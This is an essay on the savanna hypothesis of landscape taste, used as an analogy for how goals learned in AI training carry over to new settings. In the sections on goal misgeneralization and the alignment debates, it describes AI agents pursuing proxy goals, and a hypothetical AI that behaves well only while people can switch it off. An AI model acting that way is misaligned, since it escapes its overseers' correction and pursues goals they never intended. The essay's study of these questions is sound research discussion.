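# Evolved landscape preferences as a test of how learned goals carry over to new environments

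## The savanna hypothesis and the question it raises about learned goals

Parks, country estates and large gardens often share a layout: short grass, trees set singly or in clumps, some water and a long view. In *The Natural History of Art*, Richard Conniff describes such a view from the porch of his own house on the Connecticut shore. He looked out over a lawn, a footpath winding through scattered trees, a bright clearing half hidden by leaves and, beyond it, blue water. Conniff also suggested to a British aristocrat that English estates resemble the African savanna. The aristocrat, whose family had spent centuries cutting down forest for open vistas and adding water holes, was horrified and replied that the aim had been to bring out the natural character of the English countryside. Neither household needs the trees for safety or the water for drinking.

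One proposed explanation for this taste, the savanna hypothesis, is that humans inherit a liking for savanna-like landscapes, meaning grassland with scattered trees, because such places helped their ancestors survive. Savannas had food, water, long sight lines for spotting predators and trees for escaping them. People drawn to such places would have left more descendants than people who settled in worse ones, and the attraction would have outlasted the conditions that made it useful. It is still unclear how much of this is true. Rathmann, Korpela and Stojakowits (2022), in *Pleistocene Hypothesis*, are sympathetic to the general idea but consider the evidence for a preference for savanna-like environments only partial.

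The question matters beyond environmental psychology because writing on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, often compares AI training to human evolution. An AI system is trained under one set of conditions and used under others, and its developers want to know what happens to its goals when conditions change. Human evolution looks like a completed example of something similar, because selection shaped human preferences in one environment and humans now live in another. If people inherited a preference for certain landscapes, it would be a case that researchers can study by asking people to rate photographs.

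### Where the idea came from

Modern work on evolved landscape taste starts with the British geographer Jay Appleton's *The Experience of Landscape* (1975), which proposed that people like places where they can see without being seen. Such places combine what Appleton called prospect, a view over the surroundings, with refuge, a place to hide or shelter. A hilltop or a gap in the trees gives prospect. A cave, a thicket or a climbable tree gives refuge, and the edge of a wood gives both. Appleton also allowed for culture. As Rathmann and colleagues report the theory, taste in art is "an acquired preference for particular methods of satisfying inborn desires", so two societies could share the desires and paint very different pictures.

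The savanna hypothesis began with Gordon Orians, a University of Washington ecologist who studied where blackbirds settle. According to Conniff, Orians noticed during that work that people also choose places by recurring criteria: water, large trees, open space and distant views. In a 1980 chapter, Orians extended habitat selection theory from animals to humans, claiming that people are drawn to open landscapes like the savanna because conditions there helped early hominids survive and reproduce. *The Influence of the Evolutionary Past on the Mind* (Moura, Ferreira Júnior and colleagues, 2018) traces all the later experiments to this proposal.

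Rachel and Stephen Kaplan, psychologists at the University of Michigan, explained landscape preferences in terms of information. They claim that people like scenes they can make sense of and that suggest there is more to discover. Kaplan (1979), in *Perception and landscape*, breaks this into four qualities. When the scene is viewed as a flat picture, coherence is how well its parts fit together, and complexity is how much it contains. Legibility is how easily a viewer who walked into the scene could make sense of the place, and mystery is how much new information they would find there. A path that bends out of sight scores high on mystery.

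In a chapter of Altman and Wohlwill's *Behavior and the Natural Environment* (1983), the geographer Roger Ulrich argued that feeling comes before thought. Ulrich claimed that gross features of a scene, such as depth, ground texture, vegetation and water, set off a quick like or dislike that steers a person towards a place or away from it. Stephen Kaplan partly disagreed. In *Aesthetics, Affect, and Cognition* (1987), Kaplan pointed out that some of the features that predict liking seem to need a good deal of processing, which suggests that fast, unconscious thinking may come before the feeling. On Ulrich's account, selection could have left people with mostly a set of reactions to visible features, while Kaplan's account also includes some way of working out what a place would be like to move through.

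In *Biophilia* (1984), the biologist E. O. Wilson made the widest claim, that humans have an innate tendency to focus on living things. Landscape is only part of it, and Wilson credited the habitat part to Orians in an interview with NOVA, Tyson's *Lord of the Ants*. Wilson also counted the fear of snakes and predators as biophilia, which makes the idea hard to test as a whole. In the same interview, he said that the savanna still resonates when people choose homes and lay out city parks.

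These writers agree on less than one might expect from how often they are cited together. In *Do Humans Really Prefer Semi-open Natural Landscapes?*, Hägerhäll, Ode Sang and colleagues (2018) find that the theories share the idea that evolution gave humans innate preferences for environments they can understand, explore and feel safe in. Many of the theories also closely link preference to how far a person can see. Appleton, the Kaplans and Ulrich don't need the savanna for their theories, and could all be right about a species that had evolved in patchy woodland or along lake shores.

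### An older hypothesis about walking upright

A different savanna hypothesis, older and probably better known, concerns why human ancestors began to walk on two legs. It holds that tree-dwelling apes moved onto grassland as Africa dried and its forests shrank, and that walking upright helped them there. CARTA's *The Savanna "Hypothesis"*, the abstract of a talk on the idea's history, reviews the proposed advantages, which include seeing over tall grass and freeing the hands to carry or hunt. Fossils have complicated this account. Lucy, an *Australopithecus* skeleton found in Ethiopia in 1974, belonged to a species that walked upright but had curved fingers and toes, which may mean that it still relied partly on climbing.

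Either the walking hypothesis or the preference hypothesis could be true without the other. Human ancestors could have started walking upright in woodland and acquired a taste for open country much later, or started walking on grassland and never acquired a taste for it. But both hypotheses assume that our ancestors spent a long and formative period in savannas, so evidence against that assumption would weaken both. From here on, "savanna hypothesis" refers to the claim about preference.

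### The strong form and the weak form

The preference hypothesis comes in two strengths, and a good part of the disagreement over it comes from running them together.

In its strong form, the savanna hypothesis says that people everywhere prefer savanna to other biomes, the major types of natural environment such as desert, tundra and rainforest. Moura and colleagues stated this as a testable prediction that people living in different environments will show a significantly greater preference for images of savanna than for images of any other kind of landscape. The prediction is bold because a single population that clearly prefers another landscape counts against it. They found three such populations in north-eastern Brazil, two rural communities and one city, which all liked rainforest best.

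The weak form holds that people prefer features common in savannas, such as scattered trees with spreading crowns, fairly open ground, water and a view, wherever those features occur. Synek and Grammer put the hypothesis in roughly these terms in *Evolutionary Aesthetics*, where they write of "environmental key-features". Someone could like all of these features and still prefer a lush forest to a parched plain, so the Brazilian result is compatible with the weak form. Studies of whole biomes have given mixed results, according to Rathmann and colleagues, and most of the favourable findings concern only some features of savannas.

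The weak form is less likely to be wrong, but it is also less specific. Water, views and well-spaced trees occur in many habitats, so a liking for them is poor evidence that the savanna in particular produced it. Rathmann and colleagues propose that the open landscapes of ice-age Europe reinforced a preference that had formed in Africa, and they stress that savannas were mosaics of grass and woodland. If the ancestral habitat was a mosaic, and later habitats were similar mosaics, "savanna" starts to mean little more than "neither dense forest nor bare ground".

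Either form can also allow for learning, which makes it even harder to refute. In Synek and Grammer's version, people with less experience of the environment they live in should have a stronger preference for savanna-like scenes. An adult who prefers the local woods would therefore not count against the hypothesis, because experience may have masked an inherited preference. This is somewhat plausible, but it means that most of the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from studies of children.

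### Selection as a kind of training

Natural selection consistently makes heritable traits more common if they lead to more descendants, but it has no aims. "Selection objective" is shorthand for the outcome that selection favors, which is leaving descendants. Organisms need not want this outcome. A bird feeding its chicks is not trying to spread its genes, and neither is a person choosing a campsite.

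Training an AI system works in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training used in most of the examples below, a developer picks a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, the system comes to behave as if it had goals, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that these goals match the score or the developer's purpose in choosing it. The training distribution is the range of situations the system encounters during training. For humans, the counterpart is the ancestral environment, the range of conditions in which selection acted on a given trait. A learner is off distribution when it faces situations unlike the ones that shaped it. A city flat with piped water, a supermarket nearby and no predators is off distribution for human tastes in habitat.

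How a learned goal carries over to a new environment depends on whether the learner picked up the objective itself or something that merely accompanied it. A proxy goal is one that correlated with the trained or selected objective in the original setting but may not do so elsewhere. The craving for sugar is an example. *Prehistoric Emotions in the Modern World* (2014), a University of Washington article on Orians's work, quotes him describing honey as a "nutritional and energy bonanza" for early hominids. A creature that ate sweet things whenever it could did well as long as they were rare, and people still have the craving now that sugar is easy to buy.

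A taste in landscapes would work in the same way, through cues, which are perceptible features that indicate something useful that cannot be seen directly. Greenness indicates food and underground water, and a wide view indicates that predators could be spotted early. While these cues were reliable, liking how a place looked would have served people as well as knowing how many children they could raise there, and they could judge its looks at a glance. Landscape architects can now create the same looks without the benefits they once indicated.

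The comparison can hold even if modern life has created no new desires. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that humans still have roughly the drives that selection gave them, but that selection favored those drives for what they reliably caused in the ancestral environment.

### Goal misgeneralization

Machine-learning researchers call the corresponding failure in AI systems goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the case in which an agent keeps its capabilities outside its training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives a more detailed definition. The agent picks its actions by a rule, or policy, π, and its developers intend it to pursue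 a goal G. During training, π earns high reward. In a new environment, π still acts capably but earns low reward, and its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a different goal, G′. This happens only if the training environment was not diverse enough or if some proxy correlated with G in training and stopped correlating with it afterwards.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that gives a simple example of the mechanism. An agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth picking up. When keys outnumbered boxes in testing, the agent kept competently gathering keys, though most of them were now useless. Training had never given it a reason to distinguish collecting keys from opening boxes.

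Ngo and colleagues use the term capability misgeneralization for a different failure, in which the policy simply acts incompetently outside its training distribution. An agent that walked into walls in the new level would be an example. The distinction matters because the two failures have different remedies. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what its actions will cause and one that scores the outcomes. Better predictions should cure incompetence, but if the scoring is biased, they can make matters worse, because the system plans more skilfully towards the wrong thing.

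Landscapes provide examples of both failures. A thirsty traveller who misreads desert plants and digs in the wrong spot fails to find water. A homeowner with running water who digs an ornamental pond succeeds at the task, but the pond does not help them survive, as a liking for water once helped people do. Greater skill does not correct this second failure, because earth-moving machines and pumps only let the homeowner build a bigger pond.

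The comparison is inexact in places. Goal misgeneralization is a departure from what a designer intended, but evolution had no designer, so the selection objective has to stand in for the intended goal. It is also unclear whether a liking counts as a goal. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting and that its behaviour fits another goal instead. It does not require an inner representation of a goal or a "desire". A high rating for a photograph of parkland is weak evidence of behaviour in that sense. According to Rathmann and colleagues, Ulrich himself thought that the first reaction to a scene is only an impulse to act, which experience can suppress. Where people choose to live and what they pay to build would be better evidence.

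The diagnosis is also uncertain for AI systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that goal and capability failures are often hard to tell apart in practice, and that nobody could yet show conclusively that the known examples involve a learned goal that fits the definition.

Writers on alignment also dispute whether evolution is a good comparison at all. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, prefers evidence from learning within billions of individual human lives to evidence from the single evolution of our species. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes dogs as the better model. Others accept the comparison but draw a more optimistic conclusion from it. The Alignment Forum post on genetic fitness, alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, argues that people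 mostly still pursue what selection shaped them to pursue. If the savanna hypothesis is right, Conniff's porch fits both readings, because the old preference has persisted intact in Connecticut even though it now secures hardly any of the benefits it once did.

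## What rival accounts of learned goals predict

Conniff's porch fits both the optimistic and the pessimistic reading of human evolution, so it gives no reason to choose between them. We can choose only if each reading predicts something about landscape taste that could turn out to be false. Four things can happen to a goal learned in one environment when the environment changes: it can transfer intact, persist in a distorted but recognizable form, stop guiding behaviour, or be replaced by something newly learned.

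### Four possible fates of a landscape taste

Suppose for the moment that people did inherit the taste that the weak form of the savanna hypothesis describes.

If the taste had transferred completely intact, it would still lead people to places that are good for them. Those places have changed, so a quiet street near a hospital would now look as lovely as a lake shore once did, and a pond would appeal only to people who needed the water.

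A distorted taste would keep responding to the old cues even if they no longer indicated anything useful. People would pay extra for a view of water they will never drink and keep lawns greener and smoother than wild grassland. The behaviour would be new, but someone who knew the original taste could see where it came from.

If the taste had stopped guiding behaviour, where people live and what they build would show no trace of it after accounting for factors like price and commuting time. People might still rate savanna photographs slightly higher, since doing so requires no sacrifice. This outcome is hard to distinguish from the taste never having existed. It is also easy to conclude too soon that the taste has stopped guiding behaviour, because a place like an underground station may contain nothing for it to respond to.

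If new learning had replaced the inherited taste in landscapes, people's preferences would depend on their own experience. Children raised among wheat fields would prefer wheat fields, migrants' tastes would change within a few decades, and populations would differ about as much as their experiences did. The three Brazilian populations that preferred rainforest fit this pattern, but they fit equally well if there was no inherited taste to replace.

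The outcomes can also mix. Someone might choose a flat for its short commute and then hang a painting of a river valley in it. In that case, the evolved landscape preference no longer determines where they live but still determines which picture they hang.

### What counts as distortion

Golf courses have mown grass, clumps of trees, ponds and long views, but golfers don't use the ponds for drinking water or the trees to escape predators. Whether a taste for golf courses is a distortion depends on the standard used to judge it. It fails by the selection objective, because people spend money and land on golf courses with no obvious gain in descendants. But if people inherited a liking for landscapes that look this way, golf courses may completely satisfy the inherited drive.

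There is also a yardstick in between, which is whether a place supplies the particular benefits that its look used to indicate. The three can disagree about the same behaviour:

| Behaviour | More descendants? | Food, water or safety? | The look people like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forager camps beside a river with scattered trees | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A golfer joins a club with ponds and long views | No obvious effect | No | Yes |
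| A family rents a plain flat near a hospital | Possibly | Yes | No |

All three agree in the forager's case, which is how the taste could have spread. The golfer's case is the interesting one for alignment because a writer can report it as an alarming failure or a reassuring success without getting any fact wrong.

### Yudkowsky and Soares against Sotala

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about AI, judge learned goals against the selection objective. They make their argument from evolution in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Joe Carlsmith summarizes the underlying worry in an essay on AI motivations that is partly a review of the book. On this view, training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour. These drives lead to catastrophe in a more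 powerful system or in unfamiliar situations.

Soares and Yudkowsky had both argued from evolution before. Soares argued that apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Humans can reason about it, but they still don't eat or mate for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who told them to give up good food and calculate their fitness instead. Yudkowsky added that the link between human drives and reproduction survived the invention of farming and broke much later, when contraception and a lot of other technology arrived in one fast burst and many assumptions failed at once.

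For landscapes, this account predicts that the taste for river views helped people find water for as long as they drank from the rivers they admired, and stopped helping fairly abruptly once engineers could supply the water and the view separately. It also predicts that the gap between the landscapes people like and the ones that meet their needs should widen as people get better at making scenery. Neither change would have been easy to foresee from people's long record of settling in good places.

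Kaj Sotala, who wrote the Alignment Forum post on genetic fitness, rejects this yardstick. He argues that selection favours particular traits under particular conditions, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder finds all the moths with two copies pale enough to breed, along with three-quarters of those with one copy and half of those with none. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was aiming for pale moths, so it would be odd to describe the aim as a fitness of 45. The two numbers measure how much of an advantage paleness had. The arithmetic would be the same if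 birds, rather than a breeder, determined which moths survived to reproduce.

On this view, the fair question is whether people still pursue what selection favoured in them, such as sex, having children and looking after children. Sotala thinks they mostly do. He considers contraception a poor counterexample because people limited their families long before it, by infanticide and neglect. He cites a study of the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. People have always weighed their desire for children against other desires, according to circumstances. An AI trained towards a single consistent aim might then keep that aim even more reliably than people keep theirs.

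Applied to landscapes, Sotala's argument predicts that people will still like the landscapes their ancestors liked. As circumstances change, they may give this preference more or less weight against rent or a short commute, and Sotala would not call that a failure.

### The replies to Sotala

The commenter mentioned earlier, who thinks old drives with new consequences are enough for the comparison to hold, agrees with Sotala on most of the facts but does not find them reassuring. The commenter imagines an AI that always wanted to make tiny metal squiggles and pleased people only because they could switch it off. When they no longer can, it makes squiggles. Its drive has carried over perfectly, but the people who trained it were wrong about what that drive was.

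The same mistake is possible with landscape preferences. Someone watching early humans settle beside rivers could not have told whether they liked water, lush plants or the glitter of light on a surface, because a riverside offered all three. These features appear separately only when people can build places such as a dry garden or a mirrored tower.

The same commenter places drives on a scale from those that specify behaviour almost exactly, like blinking, to abstract ones, such as curiosity and the fear of death, which leave people to work out what to do. Abstract drives can suddenly produce behaviour that nobody has seen before. For most of history, humans would have appeared to have no drive to eradicate diseases, but then they eradicated smallpox out of motives they had always had. A taste in landscapes probably falls somewhere in the middle. The quick like or dislike that Ulrich described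 is close to a reflex, but it does not specify the pumps and earth-moving machines that people now use to satisfy it.

Sotala responded by separating two claims that he thinks people often confuse. He accepts the weaker claim, that behaviour may drift some unknown distance from what selection originally favoured, but rejects the stronger claim that it will by default drift until it is practically unrecognizable. A tribal warrior might find office life disgusting, but modern readers can still follow what drives the characters in Gilgamesh, and the warrior could probably understand a story about people who worked to end a disease. Sotala suggests that people have a fairly stable set of deep values, and that their tastes and identities are learned strategies for fulfilling them. He thinks that if an AI's goals generalized in this way, people would on the whole still be happy with the result.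 His critic replied that the pessimistic argument rests only on the weaker claim, which is sufficient for its conclusion.

Both accounts predict that the drive will persist in new environments, so finding that people like a photograph of a golf course would not favour either one. They differ on how much behaviour can change while the drive stays the same, and on how bad the results might be.

Another commenter defended number of descendants as the yardstick, arguing that a man could raise his genetic fitness by more than 10,000% by becoming a habitual sperm donor, while giving up almost nothing. The commenter's readers knew this and didn't act on it. Sotala replied that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them. This is a reasonable defence, but a third participant noticed a problem with it. If "what selection favoured" just means whatever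 traits people turned out to have, then people have those traits by definition, just as they have the two eyes that selection gave them. It is hard to see what observation could count against a theory like that.

One answer is to require the prediction in advance. According to another comment, an anthropologist observing humans 100,000 years ago would have noted empathy, parental feeling and a taste for revenge, and might have correctly predicted that these would last. Zack M. Davis uses a similar test in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Doomimir says that ancestral humans would have seemed to be pursuing fitness well. Simplicia doubts it, and thinks that aliens watching them could have predicted that civilized humans would care about "sex and sugar and fun". Doomimir concedes that sane aliens would have predicted this,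 but adds that they would also predict that language models will care about three things for which he has no English words.

Landscapes suit this test well. Aliens who had watched people choose campsites for a few thousand years might have listed water, large trees and a view, and then predicted something like a city park. That would count in Simplicia's favour, whereas a prediction that people with plumbing would lose interest in lakes would count against her. Unlike the aliens, present-day researchers have already seen the parks. They have to draw up their list of inherited preferences from other evidence, because a list based on parks is certain to predict parks.

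### Scenery without the forest

Alignment writers argued about landscape directly in the comments on a post in Udell's *Winding My Way Through Alignment* (2022), a series of summaries of alignment theory. Quintin Pope had argued there that humans are the best available evidence about how general learners acquire values, and that this evidence is encouraging because the vast majority of people would not destroy the world even if they could.

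Another commenter pointed to the rainforests. People have cut down a great many of them, and it is unclear whether the rest survive because people care or because nobody has cut them down yet. People who enjoy being in forests currently have a reason to protect them, but arbitrarily advanced technology could remove that reason. It might be more efficient to turn everything into computers and simulate happy animals for the people who love animals and "optimal forest scenery for the scenery-lovers". Details nobody cared about, such as the insides of the plants, would be lost.

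The scenery-lovers in this story might be entirely content, so whether their taste has carried over successfully depends on how we describe it. If they inherited a liking for the look of forests, it has transferred intact and they have more of what they like than anyone before them, but if they inherited a liking for forests themselves, they now have only a picture of what they like. Nothing in the ancestral environment could have distinguished the two likings, because people could see a forest only where there was one. Anyone who judges the outcome by the inherited drive must therefore also choose how to describe that drive, and a convenient description can make almost any outcome count as a success.

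How people react to learning that a view is artificial can narrow the choice between accounts a little. They may like the view less, or they may still enjoy it but vote to protect the real place. The commenter anticipated this sort of reply by comparing the case to sweeteners. People still mostly eat real sugar although aspartame exists, and the commenter attributes both this and the survival of rainforests to the present limits of technology. If that is right, the current popularity of real woods is only modest evidence of what people would choose if the substitute were perfect.

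Pope replied that real minds have many values at once. To preserve something, a mind needs at least some values directed at preserving it, and those values must last and have some influence on the world. A broader range of values is less likely to leave out something important. By this reasoning, a society that enjoys forest scenery, and also studies beetles, hunts deer and likes to think of wild places existing, will keep more of the forest than one that enjoys scenery alone. The other commenter was not reassured, because a broad range of values can also include harmful ones. Neither could estimate which effect would be larger, and this cannot be estimated from landscape taste alone, since it is only one of the many values people have.

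### How exact the match has to be

Carlsmith instead asks how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for the AI to be safe. He accepts much of the pessimists' case, including that if a system pursues slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard, the result would be roughly worthless by human standards. The simulated forest is a fair example, because the taste behind it is nearly right and the technology is powerful enough to discard everything that taste leaves out.

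He concludes that developers should avoid building such systems and aim for ones that follow instructions safely. The motivations that matter most for this are the ones that make a system reject harmful actions, and he thinks these can be imperfect, or even quite alien, and still work. He compares them to an image classifier that recognizes cats, which can be fooled by odd images that would fool no human and still be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those it was trained on. In the forest example, a system with peculiar ideas about trees might be safe enough if it reliably refused to clear land without permission.

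Carlsmith thinks the danger remains despite this. A system that will not take a forbidden action may find a permitted one that does nearly the same harm, and people will find it harder to predict how alien motivations apply to a new case. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motivations, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

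He also complains that people worried about alignment tend to learn from an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations and ignore its good behaviour. The same habit would distort the landscape case. Someone who counts the golf course as evidence that goals go wrong in new environments should also count the people who moved to a new continent and sensibly settled by fresh water as evidence that goals can carry over well.

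For his question, the size of a distortion matters as well as its existence. The taste for lawns has departed from the selection objective, but a person with that taste can usually still be persuaded not to water the grass in a drought. That failure is much milder than the one in the simulated forest. Mild failures are weak evidence for severe ones unless the people involved also have the power and determination to pursue the taste whatever the consequences.

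### Three conditions for the landscape case

Landscape preferences can count as evidence in this dispute only if they are inherited, the new setting differs from the ancestral one in a way that matters, and behaviour there comes from the inherited preference rather than from relearning.

Landscape preferences can show how a product of selection carries over to the modern world only if they are inherited. If children learn to like parks from their parents and picture books, culture explains the spread of parks. Agreement between societies does not rule this out, because societies copy each other's gardens. Even an inherited preference might never have been a proxy for good habitat, since some scenes could be pleasant merely because human eyes process them easily.

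The second condition excludes a move from one well-watered grassland to another, where the same features indicate the same benefits. It may also exclude some modern settings that resemble older ones in the relevant respect. Sotala cites a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson that rich societies have become more like foraging societies than farming ones, in which case small families may be an old response to familiar conditions. With landscapes, two things can change, the look and the benefits. In a city park, the look stays much the same but the benefits disappear, so the park tests whether the liking depends on the benefits. An ice sheet or an abstract painting looks unfamiliar, so it tests how the liking extends to sights that selection never acted on.

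Relearning is the hardest of the three to exclude, because people never stop learning, whereas an AI system whose training has ended may carry its goals into a new setting unchanged. Someone who likes lawns may have inherited the preference, or may associate lawns with childhood picnics or rich neighbours, and would rate the photographs the same either way. Besides testing children, researchers can look for the preference in people whose experience should have taught them the opposite. A wish to live beside a pond would be stronger evidence of an inherited preference in people whose local ponds have only ever brought mosquitoes and fever than in people who have spent pleasant afternoons in parks.

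## How selection could produce a taste for places

People could have inherited a taste for landscapes only if natural selection could produce one. Biologists who study how animals settle call their theory of how this happens habitat selection. Moore and Aborn (2000), in *Mechanisms of En Route Habitat Selection*, describe a habitat as an area with the resources and other features that allow individuals to live there and survive. They count both innate and learned responses as part of choosing a habitat.

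An animal cannot measure how well it and its young will do at a site, even though that matters most. A blackbird arriving at a marsh in spring can see reeds and open water, but it cannot know how many chicks it will raise by August. If birds differ in how they respond to reeds, and chicks partly inherit the response, the responses that lead birds to good marshes will become more common.

Prairie deer mice, which live only in the grasslands of the American Midwest, show that such a preference can develop without experience. Conniff describes how scientists reared young mice in isolation and then let them choose between grassland and other habitats. The mice almost always chose grassland. This only modestly supports a similar instinct in people, because the mice need to recognize just one habitat, while humans live in nearly every kind.

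Škorić and Kišjuhas (2020), in *Habitat selection and the evolutionary aesthetics of landscape preference*, add that the best sites are usually occupied, so a newcomer has to decide quickly and with incomplete information. They think this is why selection would have produced a feeling about places and not just a way of reasoning about them. They also report that people express landscape preferences quickly but usually can't explain them. That fits an inherited reaction, but it also fits a learned one, since people are just as bad at explaining how they recognize a familiar accent, which they certainly learned to do.

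### Three stages of choosing a place

Škorić and Kišjuhas divide the choice of habitat into three stages: encounter, explore, and exit or establish. They take the scheme from a 1991 paper by Orians and Wittenberger. Orians and Judith Heerwagen used similar stages for humans in a 1992 chapter.

When an animal enters an unfamiliar area, it decides whether to explore or move on. It bases this decision mostly on the layout, such as where the water and trees are and how far it would have to run to reach shelter. If it explores, it may find things it could not see at first, such as predators or disease. It then decides whether to settle there and for how long.

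An animal's current needs also affect how it explores. Moore and Aborn used radio transmitters to follow summer tanagers, small songbirds, during stops on migration. Lean birds moved more and visited more types of habitat than fatter ones. People who rate photographs in a laboratory are more like the fat birds, since they have eaten recently and will sleep at home whatever they choose. They also go through only the first stage.

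Appleton's idea of seeing without being seen applies mainly to the first assessment of an unfamiliar place. Closed forest gives little prospect (a clear view) and desert gives little refuge (a place to hide), while savanna gives plenty of both. For Appleton, a landscape's beauty lies in what it allows the viewer to do, so a ledge above a valley might appeal to a hunter because it has a view of the game and a rock wall behind it. Heerwagen and Orians object that this covers only the first assessment. It can also be hard to say what counts as prospect or refuge, and one critic could not tell which category darkness belonged to. Appleton kept the theory simple on purpose and, as Rathmann and colleagues report, called it "an agent of simplification".

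Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth place the preference for seeing without being seen in the first stage. A liking for paths that invite exploration belongs to the second stage, when people gather information, which is also the main focus of the Kaplans' theory.

### Understanding a scene and reacting to it

The Kaplans start from the premise that foragers needed curiosity to explore new ground and understanding to find their way home. Each of Kaplan's four qualities serves one of these needs, either when a person views the scene as a flat picture or when they walk into it. The examples below mostly follow Joye's *Architectural Lessons From Environmental Psychology* (2007).

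| | Helps people understand | Gives people more to explore |
|---|---|---|
| In the flat picture | Coherence: repeated shapes or an even texture tie the scene together | Complexity: there is a lot to look at |
| On walking in | Legibility: a prominent rock gives people something to steer by | Mystery: a winding trail disappears from view |

In some studies, mystery has been the best of the four predictors of which landscapes people like. Škorić and Kişjuhas report that the best-liked photographs in the Kaplans' early work showed either a trail disappearing around a bend or a bright clearing partly hidden by leaves.

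Mystery is also harder to connect to selection than greenness is, because researchers measure it by asking people how mysterious a scene looks. In the same 1983 volume as Ulrich's chapter, Daniel and Vining argue that such qualities are of little practical use until someone ties them to physical features. An evolutionary explanation needs the same link, since an inherited response needs something visible to trigger it. They add that if mystery produces a response, it should do so in any landscape, whether urban or rural, desert or jungle. A crooked alley should then appeal to people for the same reason as a forest path, and the taste would carry over easily to places our ancestors never saw, but it would look more like ordinary curiosity than a taste for habitats.

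In Ulrich's model, a person's mood on arrival affects what they notice. They feel a quick reaction, such as liking, interest or fear, before they have identified what is in the scene. Ulrich uses the psychologist Robert Zajonc's word "preferenda" for the features that cause this reaction, which are often too vague to support a judgement but can still produce a feeling. The person then thinks more slowly, drawing on memories and assessing whether the place is good or harmful, and this can change the feeling.

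Ulrich uses the example of a hiker to explain why particular features should matter. A thicket is complex and disordered, so the hiker can't quickly tell what is in it, and walking on could be dangerous. The hiker feels a dislike that slows them down and an interest that keeps their attention on the thicket. A bare field is easy to take in and offers little reason to explore, so it should produce only a weak reaction. The hiker should most like a scene with plenty of detail in a clear arrangement. They should also like even ground, because it makes distances easier to judge and is easier to walk on. In Ulrich's 1977 study of rural roadsides, the rank correlation between judges' ratings of the ground texture and people's liking for the scene was 0.66 for American suburbanites and 0.55 for Swedish students.

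These results fit an inherited response, but Ulrich's own explanation also allows for a learned one. He writes that an observer knows "from previous experience" that smooth ground is easier to cross, and such experience might be enough to produce the liking. The speed of the reaction doesn't show that it is inherited either. Rathmann and colleagues cite evidence that natural and urban scenes evoke different emotions within 200 milliseconds, but learned reactions can also be very fast, as when a driver reacts to brake lights.

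Survival stories are also too easy to invent for a given feature. Ulrich treats a thicket as something to avoid because it may conceal a predator, while Appleton treats it as a refuge because it can conceal a person. Both explanations are sensible, and which response selection favoured would have depended on whether thickets more often concealed predators or people.

### How a good cue goes bad

Greenness is a simpler case. Plants indicated food and water to our ancestors and also gave them shelter, according to Grinde and Patil's *Biophilia* (2009), a review that shares its title with Wilson's book. *Benefits of nature* describes an experiment in which tree canopies of various colours all calmed the people who looked at them. Bright green was the most calming, perhaps because it indicates healthy, nutritious plants.

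Suppose that half of all sites are good, and that greenness marks 90% of the good sites and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 sites, 45 are green and good and 5 are green and bad. A green site is therefore good with probability 45/50, or 0.9. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

P(good | green) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Suppose an animal raises three young on a good site and one on a bad site. If 90% of green sites are good, animals that always settle on green sites average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 young. If half of all sites are good, animals that settle at random average 2. As long as the young inherit their parents' habit and there are enough green sites for everyone, the green-seekers grow in number by 1.4 times as much each generation as the others. Starting from equal numbers, they outnumber the others by about 29 to 1 after ten generations.

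Now suppose irrigation makes 90% of the bad sites green as well. The animals still prefer green, but the probability that a green site is good is now only 45/90, or 0.5. If, in addition, only 30% of the good sites are green, the probability falls to 15/60, or 0.25.

| Setting | Good sites that are green | Bad sites that are green | Chance that a green site is good | Chance that another site is good |
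|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After irrigation | 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cue reversed | 30% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After irrigation, the green-seekers average 2 young, the same as animals that settle at random. The preference is now useless, but because it does no harm, selection doesn't remove it, and it could last for a very long time.

When the cue is reversed, the green-seekers average 1.5 young, while animals that avoid green average 2.75. Ecologists use the term "ecological trap" for a poor habitat that animals prefer because of a misleading cue. Selection would work against the preference, but only over generations, and an individual that could not learn would keep choosing poor habitat all its life.

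Modern plumbing instead changes the share of sites that are good. If it makes 99% of sites good and greenness otherwise works as it did originally, a green site is good with probability 0.999 and any other site with probability 0.917. Greenness is still a reliable cue, but ignoring it now does little harm. A Connecticut homeowner is probably closer to this situation than to a trap. A taste that has lost its use is a much milder failure than one that leads people to bad places, although the taste itself is unchanged in both cases.

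### Which landscapes selection acted in

In the example, we know how often good sites are green. Nobody has figures like these for the places where our ancestors lived, and researchers disagree even about what those places looked like.

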